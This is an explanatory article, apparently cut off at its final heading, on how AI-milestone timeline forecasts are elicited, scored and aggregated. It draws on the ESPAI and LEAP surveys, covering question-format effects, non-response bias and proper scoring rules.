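# Asking Students and Experts When AI Milestones Will Arrive: Elicitation, Polling Errors and Aggregation

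## What a timeline forecast states and how it is scored

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, a stated achievement such as driving a truck without help or doing every kind of paid work. Surveys, classroom polls and forecasting tournaments have collected these estimates from AI researchers, economists, students, experienced forecasters and the general public. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), with rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of several hundred experts. Answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Understanding why requires a precise account of what a forecast contains and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

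### From a single year to a distribution

Suppose that in 2023 someone asks an AI researcher when machines will outdo people at every task, and the researcher answers "2043". That could mean the most likely year, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or a cautious date by which the researcher would be surprised if it hadn't happened. Even if it means the 50% year, the researcher may find both 2028 and 2080 quite plausible, while a colleague who gives the same answer is nearly sure it will happen between 2040 and 2046. A government planning a ten-year programme should treat those two opinions very differently.

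The usual remedy is to ask for several points. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents chose the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. The options ran from 2012 to 5000, plus "never", and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same three probabilities with half of the 2,778 researchers who took part in the 2023 ESPAI. Their most general milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The forecasts are therefore conditional, so someone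 who expects a war to halt research for twenty years should leave that delay out of their answer.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw data and found that the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A hypothetical respondent who gave exactly those answers in 2023 would put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. These are three points on the respondent's timeline distribution, which gives the probability, for each future year, that the milestone has arrived by then. This probability can't fall from one year to the next, because a milestone that has arrived by 2050 has also arrived by 2051. The respondent's median is 2043, and the years 2028 to 2073 form an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before 2028 and a 10% chance that it has not arrived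 by 2073. That last 10% includes both "later" and "never", and the three points don't show how it is split between them.

When a survey asks separately whether a milestone will arrive by its end date, readers can easily overlook the chance that it won't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a LEAP wave in April and May 2026. The median expert put an 80% chance on most panellists agreeing, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two different questions, but these experts clearly did not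 think AGI by 2050 was more likely than not.

Filling in the curve between the points requires an assumption about its shape. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve, to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that pass exactly through all three points avoid this problem, and using them barely changes the survey's overall result. Still, respondents only typed in numbers and never saw the curves used to represent their opinions.

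An organiser can collect the points in two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, like the one above, the organiser names the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. A fixed-years question does the reverse, for example by asking how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The choice makes no difference for a consistent respondent, whose answers to both questions lie on the same curve. The table gives the imaginary respondent's answers to both, assuming straight lines between the three original points.

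| Years after the survey | Calendar year | Probability of HLMI by then | Question that would draw out this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2028 | 10% | fixed-probabilities |
| 10 | 2033 | 23% | fixed-years |
| 20 | 2043 | 50% | either |
| 40 | 2063 | 77% | fixed-years |
| 50 | 2073 | 90% | fixed-probabilities |

Real groups do not behave this way, and the fixed-years form reliably produces later dates. If only a short summary will fit, Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the distribution, such as the 20% and 80% years, rather than the median alone.

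### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. For timeline distributions, about one milestone in ten should arrive by its 10% year and about half by their median years. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so an interval of six years is sharper than one of forty-five. Gneiting et al. recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

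A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the current situation. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the state of the system before each round, with one who ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed the standard check for calibration. The second is like a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

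Calibration is also a property of many forecasts taken together. HLMI will arrive once or not at all. If someone gave it a 70% chance by 2043 and it arrives in 2041, that neither confirms the 70% nor refutes a colleague who gave 30%. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Judging a person's calibration therefore requires their forecasts on many other questions. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks, but these are not independent. If AI progress speeds up, AI will achieve many of them early, and a forecaster who misjudged the general pace once will look wrong on dozens of tasks.

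### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Unlike calibration, it gives a number for a single forecast, but that number mostly reflects luck, and the average over many forecasts is the useful measure. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Some authors add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score. The log score, which Gneiting credits to Good in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

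| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and log scores differ mainly at the extremes. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% adds little to the Brier penalty if the forecast is wrong, but it doubles the log penalty. A wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite log penalty, which later forecasts cannot offset. This is a reason to be careful with the log score in a classroom, where some students will enter 100%.

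Both rules reward you for reporting the probability you believe, but some plausible formulas don't. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus gives an example in which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Suppose you believe the chance is 70%. If you report 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If you report 100%, it is 0.7, so this formula rewards exaggeration.

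Now do the same for the Brier score. Write q for what you really believe and p for what you report. With probability q the event happens and you pay (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it does not and you pay p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Your report doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the best report is your actual belief. With q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 90%. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero again gives p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if the honest report achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better. *Proper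 scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that most recent work treats the score as a penalty instead, so it helps to check the direction before comparing figures from two papers.

The leftover term q(1 − q) reflects sharpness. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a forecaster whose evidence supports 95% expects a better score than one whose evidence supports only 60%.

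Answers in years need a different formula. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that the best single number to report is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under a squared-error penalty, and the median under an absolute-error penalty. The mean is a poor target for timelines because any probability on "never" leaves it without a finite value. For other percentiles, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses an asymmetric version of absolute error. For a 90% year, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives after the stated date and 0.1 for each year it arrives before. Stating a date one year later adds 0.1 to the penalty if the milestone has already arrived and subtracts 0.9 if it has not. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the milestone has arrived by the stated date.

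This score depends on the arrival date, so the imaginary respondent's 90% year of 2073 has no final score until HLMI arrives. Their 23% for 2033, given on a fixed-years question, gets its Brier score in 2033 whether or not HLMI has arrived by then.

Murphy and colleagues note that forecasters may lose the incentive to be truthful when their reward is not proportional to their score. If only the top forecaster in the class wins a prize, it makes sense for students to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

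### Ways of settling a question

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides what happened. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle this with a public fact when one is available. One of their questions asked for the highest accuracy any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, supplies the answer. They still had to write rules for what happens if Epoch AI changes the problems, stops publishing results because models have reached the ceiling, or finds that a model had been trained on the test. As a last resort, at least three outside experts help decide. They discarded a question on AI in school classrooms because, despite careful drafting, forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

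A larger problem with scoring a forecast against a public fact is that the fact may not be what people wanted to know. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. The organisers defined this by four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning a particular Atari game within 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a superforecaster median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour altogether or transform the world as deeply. They evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far less capable than that.

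Naming a judge avoids the drafting problem, because nobody has to define AGI. Another XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. But such a forecast is partly about Bostrom, who may apply a stricter or looser standard than the forecaster would, or change it over the years. He was born in 1973, so for 2100 the question also needs a successor to judge it. The 20.5% by 2050 is hard to reconcile with the 13% by 2070. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent, though the follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy and a larger group answered it, so some of the gap may have other causes.

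Using a panel makes the judgement less dependent on one person. A panel-vote question asks respondents to forecast what a panel will later say, as the LEAP question about AGI before 2100 does. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed how much the answer can differ from what the respondent believes about AI. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Their probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

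LEAP's actual wording adds a further step, because forecasters have to predict a share of votes rather than give a probability. Suppose you give rapid progress a 25% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Your best answer is the average share, 35%, under squared error, and the median share, 20%, under absolute error. titotal doubts that many people worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

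The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question this way because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote there would be nothing to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. That seems right, but a single answer still mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel. titotal proposes asking for the two separately, which would add only one question.

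For a milestone decades away, even a vote comes too late to reward anyone. For their long-run questions, the XPT organisers used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how close they come to other participants' forecasts, without waiting for the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than no scoring and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate answers than proper scoring. People also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as under proper scoring. The review cautions that the set-up differed from true reciprocal scoring and that the result may not carry over to other settings. AI timelines are a hard case for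 reciprocal scoring because a forecaster who thinks the whole group is making the same mistake has a financial reason to repeat it.

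## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Nobody can yet score the HLMI forecasts that AI researchers have been giving since 2016, but a long series of them shows how widely researchers disagree and which way their opinions are moving. ESPAI is the longest such series. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in 2024 and has kept nearly all the questions the same throughout, so that new wording would not change the results.

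### How AI Impacts runs the survey

The organisers invite everyone who recently published at certain venues and whose email address they can find, so a doctoral student with one co-authored paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000.

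In AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains how the team tries to get as many replies as possible. They announce the survey in advance, write to each researcher individually, offer money (about $50) and send many reminders. In 2022 the first invitations drew replies from 8–9% of recipients, and the response rate is usually about 17% after several reminders. The invitation is deliberately vague; in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would have no special reason to accept or decline. The team also asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey, an easy check that anyone writing a poll can copy.

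The survey takes about 15 minutes and contains far more questions than one person could answer in that time, so each respondent gets a random subset. In 2023 each person got four of the 39 narrower tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. On the larger milestones, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered one about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so these smaller numbers do not mean that respondents widely skipped questions, as some critics thought. Because the assignment is random, each smaller group should resemble the full set of respondents, apart from chance differences. Each person also gets either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout, and the headline figures combine the two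 groups.

Respondents to the HLMI question must ignore parts of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. They must also assume no "major negative disruption" to science, so those who think one is possible give an earlier year than they expect, and their answers don't show how much earlier.

### The aggregate date since 2016

The table gives the year in which the average of all respondents' curves reaches 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors on the list replied.

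| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The FAOL dates are decades later than the HLMI dates, although the two milestones are nearly the same, which shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

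The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the forecast as about eight years shorter because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The page puts the 2022 date at 2059, one year earlier than the figure Grace and colleagues later published, so the forecast date moved earlier by only one or two years.

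The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, AI researchers had signed two widely reported letters about safety, and governments had begun to discuss regulation, all of which might help explain the change. AI Impacts had also added four venues, whose authors might have had shorter timelines all along, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two. To check whether the change could be due to chance, the team compared the two years' answers to the fixed-probabilities questions using Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had not moved, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would turn up about once in 10,000 surveys.

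The narrower tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of them in identical words in 2022 and 2023, and on average the 50% date came forward by one year. Twenty-one moved earlier and eleven moved later. Nearer dates have less room to move, and some of the shifts are probably noise, because the 2022 survey had only about a quarter as many respondents. Still, anyone who had concluded that AI in general was progressing much faster should have given earlier dates for most of the tasks too, and about a third moved later. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15, even though their date for HLMI had come forward. Many respondents do not seem to work out their HLMI date from what they expect of particular tasks.

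The newest round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts have moved earlier again. The often-quoted 2047 forecast therefore reflects opinion in October 2023 and is out of date.

### Asking the same researchers again

AI Impacts compiles a new list of authors for each round, so the average answer may change because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. Distinguishing between the two requires surveying the same people again.

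For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. They contacted 2,652 researchers in late 2019, and 524 took part. They defined human-level machine intelligence a little more loosely, as machines that can do "every or almost every" task that humans can do now. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, and newly contacted researchers held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents. Together with the ESPAI figures of 2061 and 2060, this suggests that opinion across the field barely changed for six years.

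But the team also asked 49 people who had answered in 2016 the same question again, and their combined 50% date went from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year shift was slightly larger than the drop from 2022 to 2023 and in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. When individual answers differ by decades, the average of 49 of them can easily move that far by chance.

These researchers had no obvious reason to expect HLMI later than before, and forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier over the same three years. A small part of the shift may be mechanical, because someone who answers "50 years" in both 2016 and 2019 has moved their date three years later without changing their mind. Most of the rest could be people making a rough guess each time and giving different numbers. A stable average doesn't rule this out, since 25 people who move ten years earlier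 and 24 who move ten years later barely change it.

When surveys are three years apart, we can't separate carelessness from real changes of opinion. Repeating the questions after a week or two would solve this, because very little about AI will have changed and nearly all the difference must be noise. A teacher can easily do this with a class. If students' 50% years typically move by fifteen years within two weeks, a five-year change in one student's answer over a term can't be distinguished from noise, and even the class average is reliable only if the class is large.

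### Non-response

In 2023, about 85% of the researchers on the list did not answer. Suppose half of the respondents, or 7.5% of the list, expected HLMI by a certain year. Without information about the non-respondents, the true share for the whole list could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. The error depends on how much respondents and non-respondents differ. If non-respondents would have given dates ten years later on average, the average for the whole list would be 8.5 years later than the published one.

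Grace argues that 15% is a normal response rate. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. This is a fair defence against the charge that the survey was unusually sloppy, but it does not remove a bias that most surveys share.

The better evidence comes from comparing respondents with non-respondents. The team looked up public details of a large number of non-respondents in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, so they made up 6% to 7% of respondents but about 10% of the people on the list. Even if women's dates were ten years later than men's on average, this shortfall would move the overall average by only about four months. Researchers who did their undergraduate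 degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, this group expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with North American degrees, so a more complete sample would probably have given an earlier date.

Researchers' opinions are harder to look up than their gender or place of study. The most common suspicion is that people who worry about AI are keener to take the survey. Grace's strongest reply is that the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for everyone. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. This is a good test, but the *FAQ* applies it only to the risk figure. Researchers who think HLMI is close may also be more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about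 the future of AI. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists this as a limitation of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The obvious next step is to report HLMI dates separately for people who had and hadn't thought much about the subject.

Grace knows of a few people who stayed away because of their opinions, and a "tiny informal poll" suggested that such people might be about 10% of non-respondents. She doubts the figure is that high and says the effect would be small in any case. That is correct if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Ten per cent of non-respondents is 8.5% of the list, and if all of these people would have given a later date than everybody else, the true median would be the answer now at about the 55th percentile. But nobody knows whether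 the other non-respondents, who make up more than three-quarters of the list, do resemble the respondents. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link through which people could say why they were declining, but only about a dozen out of tens of thousands used it. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. That would be much more informative than further comparisons by gender or region.

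### Dietterich's refusal and the limits of expertise

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), refused to take part. He objected that even experts have no valid technical basis for making such predictions.

Dietterich thinks that nobody is in a position to give a date. If researchers like him decline, while colleagues who are happy to name a year accept, the published results will make the field look more confident than it is. No adjustment for non-response can fix this, because it would assign dates to people who think nobody can give one. A survey could reduce the problem by offering "I don't think I can give a meaningful answer" as an option and reporting how many people chose it.

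The *FAQ* answers the objection without naming Dietterich, and gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. First, a survey can disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, even if every number in the survey is a guess. Second, policymakers have to guess what will happen whether they regulate a technology or leave it alone, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

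The first reason is sound, but it concerns what researchers believe and doesn't answer Dietterich's point about prediction. The second is more relevant to timelines, but it shows only that somebody's guess has to be used, not that the guesses of people who publish at NeurIPS are better than those of economists, chip engineers or experienced forecasters. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more careful work. She and Dietterich have similar views on whether the surveys can predict the date, but they disagree about whether rough numbers are worth collecting when many readers will take them for precise ones.

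Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. The two skills are largely unrelated. A researcher who has spent ten years on machine translation knows which problems have proved stubborn and which recent results are exaggerated. But the HLMI date also depends on how much companies will invest, how fast chips will improve, and when robots will do jobs such as plumbing more cheaply than people. Publishing papers doesn't give researchers practice in turning any of this into a probability, and conferences don't select them for how well calibrated they are.

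In one group of ESPAI questions, researchers estimate something closer to what they know: how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they started working in it. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another twenty years at the same speed. In 2023 the median of these projections was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the projection ignores acceleration and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Human-level performance in a typical area is also much easier to reach than HLMI, which covers every task.

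Recent experience suggests that knowing about AI helps people forecast its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The comparison covers a single period in which AI moved quickly, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well, whatever their skill. It is still evidence against simply replacing AI researchers with good general forecasters.

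### Opinion and the date

The surveys are a good measure of how much researchers disagree, but the published margin of error does not show that disagreement. The margin around the average HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more researchers responded, and their views had not converged. The margin describes how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion. With enough respondents, it would shrink to almost nothing even if half of them said ten years and the other half said a hundred.

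The same disagreement appears on narrower questions. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. If it happens, everyone in the second group gets a Brier penalty of at least 0.49, and if it doesn't, everyone in the first group gets at least 0.66. A forecast of 50% would get 0.25 in either case, so a quarter of the panel will get about twice that penalty or more. Grace similarly argues that the answers to ESPAI vary so much that the typical respondent must be fairly inaccurate, although the group average might still be good.

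The surveys can also measure changes in researchers' expectations, provided that the questions, venues and averaging method stay the same. The fall between 2022 and 2023 passes the available checks, so it is good evidence of such a change. It is also a reason to distrust the date itself, because the forecast moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 a little over a year later, when much the same population of researchers answered the same question.

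## Experiments that put the same question in different forms

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but changing the form of the question can move it further than that within a single survey. AI Impacts randomly assigns people different versions of the same question to measure the effect of the wording (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so a large difference between the groups must come from the question. Each person sees only one version, so the surveys measure how much answers differ between groups, but not how inconsistent any individual is.

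### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions and the other half got fixed-years questions. The longest fixed period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. The table gives the median answers. Adamczewski compiled those for 2023, and Grace (2017) published those for 2016 in *Some survey results!*

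| Question | HLMI, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2016 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% | not asked | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | not asked | 3% | 10% |

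The two sets of HLMI answers for 2023 contradict each other. People asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20. People asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. These are raw answers, so curve fitting can't have caused the gap. In 2016, the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years, but the median probability for 40 years was again only 30%.

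The imaginary respondent who gave 5, 20 and 50 years would have answered the fixed-years questions with 23%, 50% and 77%. The real fixed-years group gave 10%, 30% and 50%.

Grace and colleagues also averaged the fitted curves for each half of the 2023 sample. The average reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years in the fixed-years half. These correspond to 2040 and 2057, and the published 2047 is a blend of the two. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that the two halves of the 2022 survey gave together, so the question form did not cause the fall between those rounds.

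The same effect appears with ordinary jobs, so the vagueness of HLMI doesn't explain it either. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years. In the other group, about 85% of people placed the 50% point within 20 years. Grace found the effect for most of the tasks and occupations in 2016. Grace also found it in earlier trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

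The answers that AI Impacts discarded suggest one possible cause. A respondent's three probabilities should never fall as the period gets longer. In 2023, about 200 of the roughly 2,750 people who answered milestone questions gave falling probabilities at least once, and some of them entered figures that added up to 100%. They had probably treated the three periods as separate. If nearly all of them were in the fixed-years half, about one in seven people in that half made this mistake.

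Others may have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. Someone who sees a 10% chance in the first decade, 15% in the second and 25% in the two after that should enter 10%, 25% and 50%. If they enter 10%, 15% and 25%, the numbers still rise, so the check doesn't catch the mistake, and they look far more sceptical than they are. Some such answers are probably still in the fixed-years results, though it is hard to say how much of the gap they explain. A poll can avoid the problem by telling respondents that each probability includes all the earlier years, and by rejecting falling answers as they are entered.

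### What laboratory experiments predict

Psychologists have compared the two kinds of question on matters with known answers. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, found that overconfidence depends heavily on the form of the answer. People who judge the probability of a given statement are much better calibrated than people who supply figures themselves, such as a low and a high estimate that should contain a country's population with 90% probability. The true value falls outside such ranges far too often.

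Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight and found the same thing. The main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. The form of the question mattered here too, and people did better when they gave the low and high figures as two separate estimates.

Juslin and colleagues later proposed an explanation based on memory, in which a person recalls a handful of similar cases and bases the answer on them. This works fairly well for a probability, because the share of recalled cases below a given figure is right on average, but it fails for a range, because a handful of cases rarely includes the extremes. If someone recalls n cases at random, the next case falls between the lowest and the highest with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). For five cases that is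 two-thirds, so a person who treats the lowest and highest as near-certain limits will be wrong a third of the time.

For timelines, this work predicts that fixed-probabilities questions, where the respondent supplies the years, will produce distributions that are too narrow. The 10% year should come too late and the 90% year too early, with the 50% year more or less unaffected. The ESPAI answers don't fit this prediction. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20, while the fixed-years group took twice as long to reach each point, at 10 and 40 years. Overconfidence may add to the gap at the far end, but some other factor is shifting the whole distribution.

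Part of the reason may be that asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that it will become that likely at some point. Asking for a probability doesn't imply this, and respondents can easily answer 0%.

### A survey in which the two forms agreed

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms to ask about a different milestone. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the others gave the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

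| Question | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two forms of the question (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 respondents, they should have been able to detect a doubling like the one in ESPAI.

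The raw answers do differ, but in their spread. People who named years gave narrower distributions around a similar middle, as the laboratory work predicts. With straight lines drawn between the points, the researchers who named years implied a chance of about 18% by 2034 and 90% by 2100, while those who stated probabilities directly gave 25% and 70%. The public's answers show the same pattern.

Respondents who named years could not answer "never", although the median researcher put a 10% chance on it and the median member of the public 25%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. The missing option could explain why the implied figure for 2100 is so high, but not why the one for 2034 is so low, because leaving out "never" should push that figure up.

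It is unclear why the form of the question shifted the whole curve in ESPAI but not here. Dreksler and colleagues used calendar years instead of numbers of years, started from the present, jumped from 2034 to 2100, and chose a subject on which few people have a date in mind. Any of these choices might have contributed to the difference.

They also asked respondents to guess both groups' median answers. The guesses tended to be earlier than the real medians, but each group guessed its own timeline accurately when the question fixed the probabilities. The form of a question can therefore affect both people's forecasts and their beliefs about other people's forecasts.

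AI researchers seem to have a poor sense of how much they disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, 44% thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, and 10% thought they differed "a lot". Yet when asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. This is a problem for panel-vote questions and reciprocal scoring, which depend on forecasters knowing what others think.

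### Asking about tasks or about occupations

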